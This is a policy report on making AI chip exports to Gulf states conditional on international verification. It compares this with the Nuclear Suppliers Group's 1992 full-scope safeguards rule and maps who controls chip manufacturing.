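# Making AI chip supply to the Gulf conditional on verification

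## What a condition of chip supply is, and why the Gulf matters to an AI agreement

A condition of chip supply is a requirement that a buyer must meet before the supplier will deliver chips, and must keep meeting to receive more. For example, if a Gulf government wanted several hundred thousand AI chips, the states that can block the sale could allow it only if the government accepted inspection of its data centres under an international AI compute agreement. Such an agreement would limit or monitor how states and companies use large amounts of AI computing power. It would rely on verification, meaning checks that show whether a party is keeping to the rules. No such agreement exists yet, so no supplier can have made one a condition of supply.

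On 23 November 2026 the United States agreed to authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) gives the split as up to 100,000 for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) The deal contains security requirements on physical and remote access to the chips and on knowing who the customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports of advanced chips, will monitor compliance. A supplier state (a government able to block exports of chips or chipmaking equipment) is therefore already attaching conditions to chips for the Gulf, and a Gulf state has agreed to them. Nobody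 has tried to attach the rules of an international agreement in the same way.

### Why the condition would attach to chips

An advanced AI chip is a processor that does many simple multiplications and additions at once, with fast memory beside it. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type first built for video games. Developers train an AI model by running data through it and repeatedly adjusting its billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes far more arithmetic than a single chip can do in a practical amount of time. Suppose a training run takes 10²⁷ operations and one chip manages 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, both round figures for illustration. One chip would need 10¹² seconds, or more than 30,000 years, while a hundred thousand chips would need 10⁷ seconds, a little under four months.

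The chips also have to exchange intermediate results throughout the training run, and a slow link leaves expensive hardware idle. Developers therefore prefer to put them in one building or on one campus, joined by very fast cabling. This makes frontier training hard to hide, since a site of that size needs its own substation and a great deal of cooling. Running a finished model requires less communication between chips, so operators can spread the work over many smaller sites.

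Chips are much easier for an inspector to track than software. Anyone who has a trained model's files can easily copy them, and a government that has let one copy go cannot recall it or know how many others exist. A chip is made in a factory, has a serial number and a delivery address, and can belong to only one buyer at a time. A supplier can also withhold the next shipment, which hurts the buyer because each generation of chips is soon slow compared with the next.

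This advantage has limits. A chip count shows what a site could do but little about what it is doing. Chips are also small enough to smuggle, and customers on another continent can rent them over the network. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. Effective verification would therefore have to cover customers and workloads as well as hardware.

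### What the Gulf states are building

Developers measure the size of an AI data centre by its electric power. One gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. A Saudi plan gives a rough way to estimate how many chips a given amount of power can support. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain, the kingdom's state-backed AI company, intends to deploy around 27,000 Nvidia GPUs and develop up to 84 MW of capacity. That is about 3.1 kilowatts per chip, presumably including the surrounding equipment, so 1 GW would support about 320,000 chips. The ratio changes with each generation of hardware, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

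A 5-GW campus in Abu Dhabi is central to the AI ambitions of the United Arab Emirates. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (May 2025) described it as the largest such deployment outside the United States, with a 1-GW data centre as its first phase. The Emirati AI firm G42 leads the project with American partners. At full capacity, the campus could draw power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). At the Saudi ratio of chips to power, it would hold about 1.6 million chips.

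It may never be a single campus, however. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Six months later, Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) cited four people familiar with the plan as saying that the 5 GW would now probably be spread across a network of sites around the country. Officials were considering putting some facilities underground and the most sensitive ones inside mountains. G42 maintained that work was progressing as planned, and Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final design. Dispersal would affect verification as well as air defence, because inspectors would have more sites to visit and satellite images would show less of any that were underground.

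Saudi Arabia's announcements are at least as large and more scattered. Humain has appointed an early contractor for the infrastructure of a 6-GW campus, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026). It has also announced a 500-MW data centre with Elon Musk and said in November 2025 that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, which would use somewhat less than 2 GW. These figures may well overlap, so they should not be added together.

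Qatar has permission for 300,000 chips, which would need about 0.9 GW, far more than its visible building work could supply. *Syntys breaks ground on 20MW Qatar data centre* (MEED, 2026) describes a site with room for perhaps 6,500 of them. Either the American operators intend to build on a much larger scale, or Qatar will not use its full allowance, which is only a ceiling. Qatari money is also going abroad. *Qatar's Qai backs UK's Drax data centre project* (MEED, 2026) reports that a joint venture of QAI and the investor Brookfield will provide capital for a data centre of more than 1 GW at a power station in northern England. Inspections of sites in Qatar would not cover an investment of that kind.

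Much less is under construction. In the UAE, work began in 2025 on Stargate UAE, the 1-GW first phase of the Abu Dhabi project, which Reuters puts at $30 billion. The first 200 MW is due in 2026. In Saudi Arabia, Humain and the developer DataVolt have started on the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5-GW campus on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). A further 100-MW site in Riyadh was still out to tender in mid-October, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). On 8 November, Humain signed two loans with the Saudi National Infrastructure Fund. They pay for grid connections for up to 1 GW but GPUs for only roughly 25 MW, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026).

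The new projects had little capacity in service by late 2026. Stargate UAE's first 200 MW was still due to go live before the end of the year, according to a newswire release of 17 November, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026). Humain's 84-MW programme was to start in the fourth quarter, with large-scale deployment from mid-2027. In Qatar, QAI was installing GPUs with MEEZA, a local data-centre operator, in October, according to Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (2026). The Gulf also has ordinary cloud data centres, such as Amazon's, but these are not frontier training clusters.

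The Gulf sites are mostly unbuilt, but they matter to an AI agreement because one of them, once finished, would be enough to get round it. A completed Stargate UAE could hold about three times the hundred thousand chips needed for the four-month training run worked out earlier. If the United States and China capped training at home and left the Gulf out, a developer could avoid the cap by training there.

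American companies will run much of this capacity. Two thirds of Qatar's chips are for American operators, and 50 MW of Humain's 84 MW is for an unnamed US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Washington could bind those companies by domestic law wherever their servers are. That would reduce the problem, but it would not cover the chips that belong to QAI, G42 and Humain themselves, and an international inspector would still need the host government's consent to enter a building in Abu Dhabi or Doha. There is little doubt whom to ask, since Humain is state-backed, QAI is a national company, and Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser.

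### Where the international talks stand

A compute agreement would mean little without the United States and China. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced that, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese statements, which agree almost word for word. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what notice each side would give the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) judged that the summit brought no major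 breakthroughs, although analysts saw some value in working groups that might keep disputes from escalating.

Expectations for the November meeting in Shenzhen were modest as well. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said beforehand that the two countries would use the dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards Bessent reported one substantive addition, an agreement between Donald Trump and Xi that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved.

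Neither the September arrangements nor the Shenzhen understanding limits compute or provides for verification, so nobody has to cap their chips, declare a data centre or admit an inspector. The incident channel works only if the side with the incident decides to use it. The military understanding would be even harder to check through chips, because a human's presence in a chain of command leaves no trace in a data centre. A shared approach to testing models might one day contribute to common rules, but for now these arrangements include nothing that a supplier could ask a Gulf state to join.

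### Security, agreement and commerce

The requirements already attached to Gulf chips serve two purposes, and a compute agreement would add a third. Officials and commentators often treat the three as one, which makes it seem that more of the work has been done than actually has.

A security condition protects the supplier. Examples are Qatar's obligations on access and customers, and the UAE's promise, reported by Reuters, to cut AI ties with China in return for American technology. The main purpose of these conditions is to prevent diversion, which is the movement of chips, or of access to them, to someone the supplier did not authorise. The supplier checks compliance and keeps the results. It can also relax the terms when relations improve, as Washington did in July 2026 when it loosened its export controls on the UAE. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips*,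 described that change as a boost to relations between two allies.

Commercial terms bring the supplier money or business. The clearest example is the UAE's promise to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. Some provisions serve two purposes. For example, reserving 200,000 of Qatar's chips for data centres run by American companies gives those companies a market and keeps the chips with operators that Washington trusts.

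An agreement condition would serve all the parties to a compute agreement, including those that sell no chips. The closest model is a rule of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal group of nuclear exporting states, that a buyer must accept international inspection of all its nuclear material. The AI equivalent, a full-scope condition, would require verification of every large AI computing site in the buyer's country, whoever supplied the chips. BIS does not need to go that far to protect American technology, but an agreement does, because a nearby cluster of Huawei chips could train the same model. The other parties would also have to see the verification results, or at least trust whoever does, and a supplier that waived the condition for a favoured customer would be cheating them.

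A security condition does not become an agreement condition just because several countries sign it. On 15 November 2026 the UAE and Qatar signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States and other partners. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) reports that the declaration records a "common understanding" of which technologies and infrastructure the AI supply chain depends on and of the need to safeguard them, and that it proposes five working groups. The declaration is part of an American effort to reduce China's advantage in technology. A compute agreement that included China would differ by requiring Gulf governments to open their sites to a body that does not work for Washington.

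Many of the same measures could still serve both purposes. An operator that already records who enters the building and who rents the chips has done some of what an international inspector would require. But the purposes can also conflict. A Gulf government that has made investments and given up Chinese partnerships to get its chips may feel that it has conceded enough, and a supplier that profits from the sale has a reason not to press for more.

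A government that wanted to attach a condition to Gulf chip supply as part of an AI agreement would do well to study the nuclear case first, then establish who can withhold chips, and only then draft the text. Next, it would have to estimate whether Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Doha would accept, and how good an alternative Huawei could offer them. Finally, it would have to decide when to bring the Gulf states into the talks and how to keep the condition in force once the chips have arrived.

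## The nuclear precedent: how full-scope safeguards became a condition of supply

On 3 April 1992, the 27 governments of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), meeting in Warsaw, agreed to stop selling reactors, nuclear fuel and specialised nuclear equipment to any non-nuclear-weapon state that had not opened all its nuclear material to international inspection. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), every state except the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China is a non-nuclear-weapon state, so the rule covered India, Pakistan and Israel whether or not they had nuclear weapons. The suppliers took seventeen years from their first meeting in 1975 to agree on the rule, and within two years there were complaints that Russia was breaking it.

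### Item-by-item and full-scope safeguards

The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna. They use accounting records, seals, cameras and visits to check that civilian nuclear material has not gone into weapons. These checks are called safeguards, and how much they reveal depends on what they cover.

Suppose a country buys one reactor abroad and builds a second by itself. Under item-by-item safeguards, inspectors visit the imported reactor and track the plutonium it produces, but they have no right to enter the home-built one, where engineers who trained on the import may be making plutonium for a bomb. Full-scope safeguards cover both reactors. The standard full-scope agreement applies to peaceful nuclear activities on the state's territory, under its jurisdiction, or "carried out under its control anywhere" (Maletta, Bromley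 and Brockmann, *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses*, 2025). Similar wording for AI might cover a data centre that a Gulf state controlled in another country.

The NPT, in force since March 1970, was the first step towards a common rule. Article III.2 bars parties from supplying a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce it, unless the material is under safeguards (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). States that had joined the treaty already had to give the IAEA access to all their peaceful nuclear activities. The article therefore mattered most for buyers that had not joined, and for them it required safeguards item by item rather than on all their nuclear activities.

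The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not define the equipment whose export required safeguards. Fifteen supplier states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to draw up a list. It became known as the trigger list because exporting anything on it would trigger safeguards. For sales to states outside the treaty, the Zangger Committee set three conditions: the material must not go into explosives, the IAEA must safeguard the exported items and the material they produced, and anyone who later received the items must accept safeguards on them too. A buyer could meet all three conditions and still run a separate, uninspected nuclear programme.

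India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974, before the committee had published its list. It had used Canadian and American technology. Stewart (2025) notes in *Finally a functional regime*, a history drawn from British archives, that the research reactor Canada had supplied carried no safeguards. The United States responded by inviting the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union, West Germany, France, Canada and Japan to talks in London. It wanted a new group because France, a major exporter, had not signed the NPT and would not join a committee that existed to interpret the treaty.

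The London group published its first guidelines in February 1978, by which time it had fifteen members. The text in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1978) improved on the Zangger conditions by applying to all non-nuclear-weapon states, whether or not they had joined the treaty, requiring physical protection against theft, and calling for restraint in selling plants for enrichment and reprocessing, the two processes that can yield bomb material. But under paragraph 4, suppliers could still transfer trigger-list items "when covered by IAEA safeguards", even if the rest of the recipient country's nuclear activities were not.

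Several members already wanted to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activity. Poland and Czechoslovakia attached letters announcing that they would supply only buyers that met this condition. The Soviet Union and East Germany declared that they would keep working for an agreement on the same principle.

### Why agreement took until 1992

France was the main obstacle to requiring full-scope safeguards. Before the group's third meeting, in September 1975, British officials counted four of the seven suppliers in favour and two more that would go along if France did. The group worked by consensus, so any one member could block the requirement. French officials regarded an export rule tied to the NPT as discriminatory, and they did not want a nuclear version of CoCom, the committee through which Western allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc.

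The British proposed a compromise they called "contamination", in which any facility that safeguarded material passed through would itself come under safeguards, so coverage would spread from the imported items through the rest of the buyer's industry. American officials doubted that France would like this any better than a full-scope rule. They hoped France might instead accept a rule requiring full coverage only for buyers of the most sensitive technology. Neither idea succeeded, and in late November 1975 France accepted the guidelines without a full-scope rule.

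After September 1977 the full Nuclear Suppliers Group did not meet again for more than thirteen years. Jimmy Carter's administration, which took office that January, cared most about reprocessing. It had persuaded France to abandon the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan, and it moved the wider argument into an international technical study. Joseph Nye, the official in charge of non-proliferation policy, later told Stewart that this had kicked the question of full-scope safeguards "into the long grass". France also argued that developing countries would see further meetings as suppliers ganging up on them.

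*The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Strulak, 1993), by the Polish diplomat who chaired the 1992 meeting, attributes the long inactivity to some suppliers' commercial interest in keeping the conditions of supply unchanged. A supplier that demands full-scope safeguards on its own risks losing the order to one that does not. Stewart's archival evidence is better for the 1970s, when France's objection was clearly tied to its refusal to join the NPT. Strulak's explanation fits the 1980s better, because Japan and West Germany had both joined the NPT but did not require full-scope safeguards until the end of the decade.

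Governments made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply one at a time. Strulak lists Canada in 1976, Australia and Sweden in 1977, the United States, Poland and Czechoslovakia in 1978, Japan in 1989 and Germany in 1990. The United Kingdom, France, Belgium and Switzerland followed, according to *Page 4 from FCO 177-96* (2023), a summary of British diplomatic papers from around the time of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1991 meeting. Those papers also record the need for a common policy among all suppliers. British officials complained in 1992 that the terms had varied between countries and that enforcement had been patchy.

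The long gap between meetings also made it harder for suppliers to coordinate. As early as 1976 the British knew that Pakistan might be buying inverters, electrical devices with ordinary industrial uses that can also drive the centrifuges in an enrichment plant. Because the group was not meeting, Britain had to approach the other manufacturing countries separately. A full-scope rule would not have covered those purchases, since inverters were not on the trigger list, but regular meetings would have given suppliers a place to agree on a response.

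By 1990 the opposition was weakening. At that year's NPT review conference, a committee recommended that suppliers require full-scope safeguards, although the conference adopted no final document. The end of the Cold War eased relations between the eastern and western members. By March 1991 France had signalled that it was ready to accept the rule, and it decided that year to join the NPT. It did not accede until 3 August 1992, four months after the Warsaw meeting, so its change of policy mattered more than its formal accession.

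Stewart and Strulak both attribute much of the group's revival to Iraq. The group met again in The Hague in March 1991, after Iraq had bought equipment from many of its members and used it in a secret weapons programme. But as a party to the NPT, Iraq was already required to accept full-scope IAEA safeguards, so it would have met the condition of supply that the group adopted in Warsaw. Its programme exposed two other weaknesses, the lack of controls on dual-use goods and the inspectors' limited ability to find what a government had not declared. Even so, the political reaction went beyond those weaknesses and helped the proposal to require full-scope safeguards, which most members had already put into national law.

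Stewart adds that the decision was fairly easy by then, partly because once France had decided to join the NPT, the rule would not disturb trade among the group's own members. The five nuclear-weapon states were exempt as buyers, and the other members had accepted full-scope safeguards through the treaty, so only countries outside the group would have to change anything.

### How paragraph 4 works

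The Warsaw decision, published as the IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992), is less than two pages long. Paragraph 4 of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) now contains its contents, with some additions.

Under paragraph 4(a), a supplier should transfer trigger-list items to a non-nuclear-weapon state only when that state has "brought into force", and not merely signed, an agreement with the IAEA covering all nuclear material in its present and future peaceful activities. The buyer must also promise that, if the agreement ends, it will accept safeguards on everything the supplier has sent and whatever those items have produced. If the IAEA can no longer inspect, supplier and buyer should devise their own checks, and a buyer that rejects them should return the items on request.

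Paragraph 4(b) makes an exception for safety. In exceptional cases, a supplier may authorise a transfer to a country without a full-scope safeguards agreement if the supplier considers the items essential to the safe operation of an existing facility and that facility is under safeguards. It should inform the other suppliers and consult them "if appropriate", but it does not need their permission.

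Paragraph 4(c) of the guidelines exempts agreements made on or before 3 April 1992 from the rule. For a country that adopts the guidelines later, the cut-off is the date of adoption, so its existing contracts are also exempt. A similar clause in a compute agreement could exempt a great many chips, because the United States has already agreed to authorise exports to Qatar through 2028.

Under paragraph 4(d), exempt items must still be under safeguards, and suppliers promise to try to bring such deals under the full rule as early as possible. Paragraph 4(e) lets each supplier add its own conditions, so the common rule is a minimum. The United States adds its conditions through bilateral nuclear cooperation agreements, including one it concluded with the UAE in 2009.

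Paragraph 9 guards against buyers using resale to get around the rule. A buyer that does not require full-scope safeguards from its own customers needs the original supplier's consent before passing on trigger-list items.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) guidelines are not binding in international law. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), which contains the NSG's account of its own history, describes a group of 48 governments with no formal secretariat and no collective decisions on export licences. Members promise to apply the guidelines through national law, but each decides for itself whether a sale complies, so a member can make a doubtful sale by interpreting an exception generously. Changing the guidelines requires unanimity, which allows any single member to block an improvement.

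### Russian fuel, Chinese reactors and the waiver for India

Russia was the first supplier to test the rule. Stewart records that suppliers were concerned in 1994 about Russian plans to provide India with enriched uranium and a nuclear power plant. Russia later relied on the safety exception to send low-enriched fuel to India's reactors at Tarapur, whose fuel supply had long been in dispute. *Stronger International Safeguards as a Condition of Supply to Nuclear Energy Programs* (Bowen, 2021) dates the exports to 2001 and notes that critics saw them as undermining the rule.

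The objection is easy to understand, because a reactor needs fuel to produce electricity whether or not there is any danger. If ordinary fuel counts as a safety measure, the exception can cover almost any running reactor. But the guidelines left the judgement to the supplier, so Russia did not have to persuade the other members, who could only protest.

China used the clause exempting older contracts to supply reactors to Pakistan. When it joined the NSG in 2004, it reportedly declared that two power reactors for the Chashma site fell under earlier commitments. In 2010 it announced two more and maintained that they were also exempt. Pakistan had not joined the NPT and kept some of its facilities closed to inspectors, so the ordinary rule would have barred China from supplying it with reactors.

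Of the two uses of an exception, China's did more damage. China supplied new reactors, which enlarge the buyer's programme, whereas fuel keeps an existing plant running. It announced the second pair six years after it had joined, so an exemption meant for signed contracts came to protect a continuing commercial relationship. The text does not require states to list exempt contracts when they join. Such a list would have made China's later claim much easier to judge.

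India obtained an open exemption from the full-scope safeguards rule. In July 2005, the United States and India announced plans to cooperate on civil nuclear energy, which the rule would have prevented. The United States took a draft exemption to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose members adopted it by consensus in Vienna on 6 September 2008, according to the group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008).

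The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2008) waiver allows members to supply India "notwithstanding" paragraphs 4(a), 4(b) and 4(c), provided the items go to civilian facilities under IAEA safeguards. Members noted that India had committed in return to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, sign an Additional Protocol (an agreement giving inspectors wider rights) for the civilian part, control its own exports, avoid spreading enrichment and reprocessing technology, and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. Members report approved transfers to each other at every plenary meeting and can call for consultations if circumstances change, for example after a test.

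The strength of that last provision was immediately disputed. Varadarajan (2008) reported that Argentina and Brazil, defending their own access to enrichment and reprocessing, had secured the phrase "without prejudice to national positions". Indian officials read it as giving friendly suppliers more room to keep supplying if others demanded a cut-off. Varadarajan also wrote that only a consensus decision could terminate supplies. That holds for a collective cut-off, but any one supplier could still refuse further licences.

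The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Proposal for India-Specific Exemption from Nuclear Suppliers Group Guidelines* (2008) raised the more basic objection that imported fuel would free India's limited uranium for weapons. For example, a hypothetical country that mines 500 tonnes of uranium a year and needs 400 for its power stations has 100 left for bombs. If it imports the 400, it can use all 500 for bombs, even though every imported tonne stays under safeguards. A government could make the same substitution with chips by running its declared work on imported Nvidia processors and moving its Huawei chips to a site that no inspector visits.

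The waiver kept a barrier to selling India enrichment and reprocessing technology. Some governments wanted it to ban these sales outright. The United States talked them out of this partly because the group was already discussing general criteria for such sales, including NPT membership, the Arms Control Association reported. The group adopted those criteria in 2011, and they still exclude India.

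The waiver damaged the full-scope rule more than the Russian and Chinese sales did. Moscow and Beijing had both claimed to be acting within the rule, whereas in 2008 the whole Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to set it aside for India, which had refused full-scope safeguards for decades. The group did so at the request of the United States, which had founded it in response to India's nuclear test. Pakistan has complained of special treatment ever since. The open procedure had some merit, since it attached reporting duties and obtained real, if partial, access for inspectors. But other holdouts also learned from it that a sufficiently important buyer might wait for better terms.

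### The unfinished attempt to require wider inspections

Iraq and North Korea had shown that a government could declare some of its nuclear material and hide the rest. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places, so they can look for undeclared activity as well as check what a state has declared.

The obvious next step would have been to add the Additional Protocol to paragraph 4 of the NSG guidelines. In 2000 the NSG encouraged states to sign the protocol, and in 2005 it discussed making it a condition of supply. In 2006 it adopted an "approach" to further discussions, but these had not produced a general condition when Bowen wrote in 2021, and the 2023 guidelines do not contain one.

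Some members had reasons to oppose a strict rule making an Additional Protocol a condition of supply. In 2021 Argentina and Brazil had not signed a protocol, and Belarus had signed one but not brought it into force. All three were operating power reactors and needed foreign supplies. The rule would have cut them off, and each could veto it. China also had a commercial reason to hesitate, because it was supplying Pakistan, which had no protocol.

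Buyers also objected on principle. Article IV of the NPT recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states, argues that the treaty requires nothing beyond full-scope safeguards. Brazil considers the Additional Protocol an unfair burden while the nuclear-weapon states fall short on disarmament. China has increasingly sided with such complaints about export controls, although it belongs to the NSG.

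In 2011 the group agreed to require the protocol for enrichment and reprocessing technology, but it accepted a regional system of accounting and control as an alternative, which suited Argentina and Brazil because they already had one. Bowen suggests ways to extend the requirement to other exports, such as exempting older contracts or announcing a start date several years ahead. Exempting older contracts would make agreement easier, but it would also reopen the gap that China used for Chashma.

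Many states have accepted the Additional Protocol even though suppliers have not made it a general condition of supply. Maletta and colleagues count 182 states with full-scope agreements at the end of 2024, 142 of which also had an Additional Protocol in force. Bowen's 2021 list of states without an Additional Protocol includes Saudi Arabia and Qatar but not the UAE. The NSG's experience suggests that a compute agreement should settle its inspection rights before suppliers adopt the supply condition, because strengthening those rights later would need the consent of governments that benefit from weaker ones.

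### Whether the condition changed buyers' decisions

Most states with full-scope safeguards agreements accepted them because the NPT obliges non-nuclear-weapon parties to do so, so the large number of agreements is weak evidence of the supply condition's effect. A better test is the small group of states that had significant nuclear programmes and stayed outside the treaty for a long time. Of these, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa eventually opened their entire programmes to inspection, while India, Pakistan and Israel did not.

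The dates suggest that the Warsaw rule, adopted in April 1992, was not what persuaded South Africa, Argentina and Brazil to accept full-scope safeguards. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, and Argentina and Brazil signed an agreement for full-scope safeguards with the IAEA and their joint inspection agency in December 1991.

Pressure from individual suppliers may still have contributed. West Germany had sold reactors to both Argentina and Brazil, and Germany adopted the full-scope requirement in 1990, shortly before the two countries accepted full-scope safeguards. Their safeguards agreement did not enter into force until 1994, so the suppliers' common rule may also have hurried ratification. Argentina was also attracted by the prospect of becoming a respectable exporter, a motive separate from any rule about imports. It adopted the NSG's guidelines in December 1992, and a few months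 later Strulak considered its membership imminent.

Domestic and regional changes did at least as much as supplier pressure to bring Argentina, Brazil and South Africa under full-scope safeguards. Civilian governments had replaced military rule in Argentina and Brazil during the 1980s, and the two countries had begun to let each other into their nuclear sites. South Africa's government was ending apartheid, its war in Angola was over, and it had dismantled its small nuclear arsenal before it admitted inspectors. In each case, the reason for keeping an uninspected programme had weakened before the suppliers jointly agreed to require such safeguards.

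India, Pakistan and Israel did not accept full-scope safeguards. India and Pakistan each faced a nuclear-armed rival, and Israel regarded its undeclared nuclear capability as a guarantee of survival. The three also differed in how much a loss of foreign supply could hurt them. Israel had no nuclear power stations to fuel, and Pakistan could buy from China. Only India, which had a large civilian programme and too little uranium, eventually bargained, offering inspection of its civilian sites while keeping its military sites closed.

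India's case is therefore the best evidence that withholding supply has an effect, but a limited one. Years of restricted trade, and the prospect of ending the restrictions, led India to accept partial safeguards, though its government was never going to give up its weapons. According to the NSG's own history, almost all refusals of export licences have concerned states with unsafeguarded programmes. This shows that suppliers often enforced the rule, but not that refusals changed any state's policy. Six countries are too few to separate these causes. Most plausibly, a supply condition can persuade a government whose reasons for refusing safeguards are already fading, and can win some concessions from one that badly needs the goods, but it seldom overcomes a strong security motive.

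### What carries over to chips

The nuclear suppliers had a great advantage over anyone who tried this with chips, because they could make an existing agreement a condition of trade. By 1992 the NPT had been in force for 22 years, the IAEA had a standard full-scope safeguards agreement, and most potential buyers had already accepted it. There are proposals for an AI agreement modelled on the NPT, but no inspectorate exists that could visit a data centre in Riyadh.

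The nuclear treaty also recognised buyers' right to peaceful technology in return. Gulf governments have no equivalent right to chips. That gives suppliers more freedom to refuse, but it also makes any condition they set look more like the work of a cartel. Critics have made that charge against the NSG since the 1970s, even with the treaty behind it.

Delay also matters more for AI chips than it did for reactors. The nuclear suppliers spent seventeen years on a rule, and it still applied to most of the reactors that buyers would want later. With AI, even a three-year delay could leave several generations of chips installed under older contracts.

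| Feature | Nuclear supply | Advanced AI chips | Does the precedent carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of suppliers | Seven states in the first talks, 27 members in 1992 and 48 now | A few states can withhold the best chips; Huawei is the main Chinese alternative | Partly. Fewer governments have to agree, but one major supplier outside the rule could defeat it |
| Existing inspectorate | The IAEA had decades of experience before the 1992 rule | None for AI computing sites | No. Someone must create or appoint inspectors before a buyer can comply |
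| Existing treaty | The NPT already bound most buyers to full-scope safeguards | No compute agreement exists | No. Suppliers would have to agree on the obligation as well as the condition |
| Speed of obsolescence | Reactors last for decades but need regular fuel | Chips fall behind within a few years but need no fuel from the supplier | Partly. The supplier's influence comes from the next generation of chips, and installed chips keep working without it |
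| Remote use | Nuclear material has to be physically present where someone uses it | Customers can rent chips from another country | Only for the hardware. Inspectors would also need to check customers and workloads |

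## Finding who can withhold chips and what they already ask of the Gulf

The Nuclear Suppliers Group needed 27 governments to agree on its condition, but the United States can by itself block almost every sale of advanced AI chips. Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan each control a part of production that the industry would need years to replace. Washington has set terms for Gulf buyers through export licences since 2023, and also through a list of approved recipients in the UAE since July 2026.

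### Who makes the chips

Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design most of the AI chips that Gulf buyers want, but neither owns a factory. They send their designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which prints the circuits on silicon wafers and usually also joins the processor to its memory. Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres and rely on TSMC too. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States also run advanced factories, but engineers lay out each chip for one factory's process, so Nvidia could not move a design to either company quickly.

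TSMC depends in turn on equipment from abroad. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print a chip's finest features. Japan's Tokyo Electron makes the machines that coat the wafers before that step and develop them afterward, and Japanese chemical firms supply much of the light-sensitive coating. American companies make many of the tools that deposit, etch and inspect the layers. The memory beside the processor comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, with the American firm Micron a smaller third supplier.

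| Government | What its companies supply | How soon a refusal would affect a Gulf buyer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip designs, design software, factory tools, some memory | At the next delivery |
| Taiwan | Most advanced manufacturing and packaging | At the next delivery from Taiwan |
| South Korea | Most of the fast memory; Samsung's factories | Within months, once assemblers ran out of memory |
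| Japan | Coating machines and chemicals | Within months for chemicals, over years for machines |
| Netherlands | Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | Over years, as factories failed to expand or lost servicing |

The governments lower in the table could damage the whole industry but would struggle to cut off a single customer. If the Dutch government withheld a lithography machine from TSMC, it would hurt chip supply to Texas as much as to Riyadh. To put a condition on Gulf sales alone, the Dutch, Japanese and Korean governments would have to make their companies obtain promises from TSMC or Nvidia about where the finished chips would go.

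### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The US government controls chips shipped from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi even if they never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, US export regulations cover a foreign-made item if its maker used certain American technology or software, or made it in a plant whose essential equipment came from such technology. Nvidia processors easily meet this test because Americans designed them and TSMC's production lines contain American tools.

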